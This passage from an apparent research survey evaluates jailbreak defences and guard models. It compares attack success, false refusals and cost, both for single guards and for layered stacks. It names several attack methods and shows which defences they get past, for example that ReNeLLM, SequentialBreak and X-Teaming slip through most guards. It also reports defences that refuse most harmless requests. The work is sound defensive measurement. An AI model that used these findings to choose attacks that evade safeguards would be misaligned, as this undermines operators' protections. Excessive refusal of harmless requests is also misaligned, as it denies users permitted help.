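WildGuard blocked every text request to both Pixtral and InternVL3, but it prevented far more harm on Pixtral because InternVL3 already refused 96 of the 100 requests without a guard. Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 text requests on InternVL3, or 84% of the refusals, but attack success was 5% with or without it.

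The encoded attacks show the same problem. In the test where WildGuard's share was 45%, it blocked 28 prompts, but attack success fell only from 57% to 48%, which could be chance. Across both models and two types of encoding, WildGuard blocked 116 of 400 prompts, and the number of successful attacks fell by 59. In a repeat of the experiment, it blocked 115, and successful attacks fell by 76. By this rough count, between a third and a half of the blocks stopped attacks that would have failed anyway.

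Zhang, Guan and colleagues stress that a system can be safe even when its guard contributes nothing. WildGuard received none of the image requests, but the system was still fairly safe because InternVL3 refused most of them itself. An operator who credited WildGuard and replaced InternVL3 with Pixtral would have a much less safe system. Pratap and colleagues likewise found that, against single-turn attacks, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of defence.

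A guardrail's benefit also varies between newer models. *Alignment Is Local* (2026) tested agents that operate graphical interfaces, with and without the same guardrail.

| Model | Attack success without guardrail | Attack success with guardrail | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 76.7% | 37.2% | 39.5 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.1% | 14.5% | 25.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.7% | 23.8% | 9.9 points |

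Claude was the safest of the three models without the guardrail and gained the least from it. The guardrail helped Qwen about four times as much, though Qwen's attack success rate remained higher than Claude's. A reader who saw only the guarded results could not tell how much the guardrail had helped each model.

For many zero-shot defences, comparing runs with and without the defence is the only practical way to measure its contribution. With a safety reminder, for example, the target model itself makes every refusal, so researchers can't count the defence's blocks separately.

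### Refusing harmless requests

A defence can get a perfect safety score by refusing everything, as Prompt Guard's results on XSTest showed. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested SelfDefend, which asks a model to screen requests, on Mistral 7B. With SelfDefend, the system accepted 1% of harmful XSTest prompts, down from 28%. But it also fully refused 80.8% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 0.4%, and 67.7% of ordinary requests from real users, up from 2.0%.

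Mistral refused harmful XSTest prompts about 70 percentage points more often than harmless ones, but adding SelfDefend cut that difference to about 18 points. The defence did much less damage on Llama 3.1 8B, where it fully refused 17.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts and 4.4% of the ordinary requests.

False refusals also need a comparison with the undefended model. When Zhang, Guan and colleagues sent 100 harmless text requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it refused 11 without a defence and 91 with SAGE. When they attached an unrelated image to each request, it refused all 100 with SAGE, but it had already refused 78 without a defence. Attacks in that setting succeeded at most 1% of the time with SAGE, but the defended model also refused every harmless request.

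Encoded prompts can also make a model look safer than it is, even with no added defence. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced letters with similar-looking characters in 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on related topics. They placed each altered request in a template that mentioned the encoding and asked the model to work with it. The table shows how often four models refused.

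| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Encoded, harmful | Encoded, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Llama refused harmless encoded requests as often as harmful ones, but a test that used only harmful encoded requests would rank it as the safest model. Encoding sharply increased Mistral's refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, so testing only harmful ones would make it appear to become much safer.

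Llama refused largely because of the template. When given the template with the request in ordinary letters, Llama still refused 83% of harmless requests, while Qwen refused 12%. The type of encoding also affected refusals. With bold mathematical letters, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones.

Researchers can check for this problem by disguising harmless requests in the same way as harmful ones. A standard false refusal test such as XSTest might not reveal it, because the test's prompts are in plain text and Llama refused only 10% of the harmless requests when they were in plain text.

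## Are several defences better than one, and what do they cost?

Operators often run several defences together, hoping that one will catch what another misses. An extra defence improves security only if it stops attacks that the others let through. It also adds delay, computation and false refusals.

### Why the failures have to differ

Suppose two guards each miss 10 of 100 attacks. If they miss the same ten, using both is no better than using one. If their mistakes are unrelated, only about one attack gets past both. In general, if the guards miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, the share that gets past both is

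p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With two 10% miss rates and a correlation of 0.4, 4.6% of attacks get through instead of 1%.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often two defences miss the same attacks, using 560 dangerous actions that an AI agent might propose. Two Claude models acting as judges each missed 10.5%. If their errors had been unrelated, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did. Yang also tested 174 fixed rules that search the text of an action for dangerous patterns. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, about what unrelated errors would give.

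To compare such pairs, Yang calculates how many independent layers would give the same result:

n = ln P / ln g,

where P is the share of actions that gets past every layer and g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. Pairs of judges were worth 1.2 to 1.6 layers, and the rules plus one judge 1.8 to 2.1. Choosing judges from different companies brought no clear advantage.

A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to the other layers. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rules' miss rate by 20%, but they caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. The rules also missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in a test set covering areas they were not written for. No attacker in these tests adapted to the defences, but someone who knew the rules could word an action so that none of them matched.

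### Seven layers under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven defences around Vicuna 7B and let an attacker search for fluent prompts that would get past all of them. The defences were a windowed perplexity filter, a check for unusual tokens, two probes (small classifiers that read the model's activations), a trained guard, a safety prompt, and a SmoothLLM-style vote over four damaged copies of the prompt. The table also covers smaller combinations, each with 300 attempts.

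| Layers | Attack success | Attack success with the best single layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | – |
| Perplexity filter and token check | 72.3% | 72.0% |
| Two probes | 74.7% | 72.7% |
| Probe and safety prompt | 75.7% | 73.0% |
| Token check and smoothing | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Six layers, without the trained guard | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| All seven | 2.3% | 3.0% |

None of the four pairs of defences did better than the stronger defence in the pair. Six layers together did better than any one of them, but the real rate was ten points higher than the 47.3% suggested by testing each layer separately. With all seven layers, the trained guard provided almost all the protection.

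That guard did much worse against a second attacker, a language model that rewrote its own prompts. The attacker succeeded 22% of the time with no defence and 19% with the guard. The comparison may understate the guard's value, because each search against a defence continued from the prompts found with no defence. Even so, a stack that depends on one strong layer can look safe if it is tested against only one kind of attack.

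### CASCADE's combinations

Luo and Han looked for good combinations among 15 defences that act in three places: input guards, which block requests; input modification, which adds to or alters the prompt; and output guards, which block answers. Testing every combination against all 19 attacks would have cost too much, so they narrowed the choice in four steps:

1. They ran the attacks on undefended models, giving attacks of the same type equal query budgets, and kept five.
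2. They measured how the defences in each place, alone and together, affected ordinary answers, and kept those that did the least damage.
3. They tested the remaining defences against the five attacks and chose the best options for each place.
4. They combined these options across places and repeated both kinds of test.

SmoothLLM and the windowed perplexity filter did not get past the second step. The next table shows why some of the remaining defences work well together. It gives the share of 100 harmful goals that each attack achieved on Vicuna. SAA and DSN both use optimised suffixes, refusal suppression forbids the usual wording of a refusal, and SequentialBreak hides the request among other questions or inside a game.

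| Defence | SAA | DSN | Refusal suppression | SequentialBreak | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93% | 94% | 100% | 91% |
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 1% | 94% | 100% | 94% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 57% | 94% |
| Perplexity filter and Prompt Guard 2 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 57% | 86% |
| Two input guards: Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard | 0% | 16% | 0% | 19% | 48% |
| Two output guards: Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard | 4% | 7% | 2% | 56% | 11% |
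| All four guards | 3% | 0% | 2% | 20% | 4% |

The perplexity filter catches the DSN suffixes that Prompt Guard 2 often misses, and Prompt Guard 2 catches two attacks that the filter misses completely. The output guards stop most of the ReNeLLM attacks that get past the two input guards, but add nothing against SequentialBreak. The small rates for SAA and refusal suppression in the last row are odd, because the input guards alone blocked both attacks completely. These rates may reflect a difference between runs.

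Luo and Han recommend three combinations of defences, each for a different priority. The fall in attack success is an average over the five attacks, and the change in answer quality is the relative change in AlpacaEval scores.

| Priority | Input guards | Added text | Output guards | Fall in attack success | Change in answer quality | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Prompt Guard 2, gpt-oss-safeguard | Self-reminder | Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, GuardReasoner | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 s |
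| Answer quality | Prompt Guard 2, gpt-oss-safeguard | None | Llama Guard 3, WildGuard | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 s |
| Low memory use | Prompt Guard 2, WildGuard | None | None | 86.7% | −9.6% | None |

The self-reminder is the only zero-shot component, since all the guards are trained. Alone, it reduced attack success by 18.1%. Adding it to the guards in the first row raised the reduction from 95.9% to 97.4%, but increased the loss of answer quality from 8.2% to 9.2%. Its effect varied between attacks. On GPT-3.5, SequentialBreak's success rate fell from 15% to 6%, but ReNeLLM's rose from 1% to 7%. The pattern was the same on Vicuna. The reminder changes the answers that the output guards check, which could make some harmful answers harder to detect, but differences this small could also be due to chance.

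An average reduction can hide a serious weakness. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the low-memory combination reduced attack success by an average of 84.8%, yet ReNeLLM still succeeded on 57% of goals. The average also gives every attack equal weight, regardless of how often it succeeded without the defence. On GPT-5.4 mini, stopping DSN, which had succeeded on 2% of goals, counted as much as stopping SAA, which had succeeded on 74%.

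The low-memory combination refused 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts on both newer models. The other two combinations refused between 7.2% and 8.0%. On GPT-5.4 mini, the combination recommended for answer quality refused slightly more than the security one.

These recommendations rest on single-message, black-box attacks that were not tailored to any defence. Luo and Han also switched off reasoning in the target models that had it, so it is unclear how the combinations would work with reasoning on. Stronger tests give reason for caution. An attacker with ten attempts reached almost half of the goals on Qwen despite Bayoumi and colleagues' layered defence, and Alotaibi and Ahmed cite work in which attackers defeated a pipeline by breaking its stages one after another.

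### Security, speed and false alarms

Wang, Ji and colleagues, some of whom also created SelfDefend, compared nine guards on the same nine attacks. Two of these attacks spread a harmful request over several turns. The table shows average attack success for some of the guards. The delay score runs from 1 for the shortest added delay to 0 for the longest.

| Guard | Llama 3 8B | Vicuna 13B | Delay score |
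|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 62.3% | – |
| Perplexity filter | 23.9% | 57.0% | 0.97 |
| SmoothLLM | 30.3% | 53.7% | 0.82 |
| SelfDefend, intent prompt | 15.0% | 19.9% | 0.97 |
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 34.3% | 0.99 |
| WildGuard, reading requests | 14.3% | 18.5% | 0.88 |
| WildGuard, reading answers | 15.8% | 22.5% | 0.74 |
| GuardReasoner, reading requests | 13.5% | 15.6% | 0.18 |

The paper reports an average attack success rate of 64.9% for undefended Vicuna, but its nine individual rates average 62.3%. SmoothLLM's poor result on Llama 3 comes entirely from a multi-turn attack called ActorAttack, whose success rate rose from 22.7% without the defence to 89.3% with it. On both models, the published success rate for ActorAttack equals the share of its prompts that passed SmoothLLM, so the researchers may have scored this attack differently from the others.

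SelfDefend did well and added little delay, but this result may not show what a model can do without fine-tuning. SelfDefend used about as much memory as guards with seven billion parameters, which suggests that the researchers ran the fine-tuned version.

Most guards added no more than about half a second. GuardReasoner was among the slowest because it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. WildGuard was slower when it read answers than when it read only requests, but it flagged under 5% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts instead of over 10%. SelfDefend's direct prompt flagged 22.1% of them.

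The researchers also combined security, delay, memory and false alarms into one score. Prompt Guard came first even though about 60% of attack prompts got past it, because it is small, fast and rarely flags harmless requests. An operator who cares mainly about security would rank the guards differently.

All the guards were weak against X-Teaming, an attack in which several models work together to plan and revise a conversation. On Llama 3, it succeeded 64% of the time against Gradient Cuff and at least 85% of the time against every other guard. Combining guards that all fail against the same kind of attack is unlikely to help much, although X-Teaming adapted to each guard separately and the researchers did not test combinations.

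### What each layer costs to run

The number of extra model calls follows from how a defence works.

| Defence | Extra work per request |
|---|---|
| Self-reminder | The model reads a few dozen more words |
| Guard that reads the request | One short call, which can run alongside the target model |
| Guard that reads the answer | One short call after the answer is complete |
| CourtGuard, two rounds of debate | Five calls |
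| SmoothLLM, ten copies | Nine more full answers |
| Semantic smoothing, ten copies | Ten rewrites and nine more full answers |

Suppose a request has 500 tokens and its answer has 300, and writing a token costs four times as much as reading one. An undefended answer then costs 500 + 4 × 300 = 1,700 units. SmoothLLM with ten copies costs about 17,000 units. A guard of similar size that reads the answer and a 50-token question, then writes a five-token verdict, adds 350 + 4 × 5 = 370 units, or 22%, to the undefended cost.

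Running the ten copies at the same time shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation, so a smoothing defence can be fairly quick and still use a lot of computing power.

### How false refusals add up

If any layer can block a request, each layer adds its own mistakes. Two independent checks that each refuse 5% of harmless requests together refuse

1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.

Suppose five checks each refuse 5% of harmless requests, and a request is blocked if any check refuses it. If their errors are independent, together they refuse 22.6% of harmless requests. If they all flag the same harmless requests, the total stays at 5%. Overlap in false refusals therefore reduces the total, but overlap in the attacks the checks miss weakens security.

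An operator could instead block a request only when both checks flag it. Two independent checks would then refuse 0.25% of harmless requests. But if each misses 10% of attacks, 19% would get through, because an attack would need to get past only one of them.

Real layers can refuse more harmless prompts than this arithmetic suggests. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, Vicuna alone refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts. Tested one at a time, the seven layers refused 60 different prompts between them. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no single layer refused. The researchers attribute the extra refusals to layers that change how the model answers, such as the safety prompt and the vote over damaged copies.

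The stack refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench. Both sets contain prompts that resemble harmful ones, so everyday users would probably see fewer refusals. Still, the trained guard alone allowed 3.0% of the fluent attacks and refused 26 of the first 100 harmless prompts. Adding the other six layers lowered attack success by less than one percentage point and more than tripled the refusals.

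### Which defence to add

A zero-shot layer makes most sense for an operator who cannot change the target model or run another one, or who has to enforce a new policy before anyone has collected training examples. A prompt can also serve as a stopgap against a new attack while developers prepare a more thorough fix.

An operator who cannot access the target model's weights can still use a trained guard, because many guards read only text. For example, an operator who pays for a model through an API can run Prompt Guard 2, which has only 86 million parameters. In Luo and Han's tests, Prompt Guard 2 reduced attack success by 54.0% and answer quality by 0.8%, while the self-reminder reduced them by 18.1% and 6.7%. The trained guard looks like the better choice for anyone able to host a small classifier, although it did little against ReNeLLM.

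Training is also more attractive when an operator handles many requests, because many defences that avoid it need extra computation for every request, as Xu and colleagues note. If training costs $10,000 and saves a tenth of a cent per request, it pays for itself after ten million requests. But each new target model needs its own fine-tuning, so an operator who changes models often may never recover the cost.

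Restricting what an agent can do is often more worthwhile than adding another model judge. An assistant without permission to transfer money cannot do so, however persuasive an injected instruction is. Checking each proposed action against rules is weaker than removing a permission, because an attacker may find wording the rules don't cover. But Yang's results suggest that such rules can catch actions a model judge misses.

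Some agents need risky permissions to do their work, and an operator can require a person to approve risky actions. This protects the system only if someone reviews them. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4% of dangerous actions when those referred to a person counted as caught, and 9.8% when they did not.
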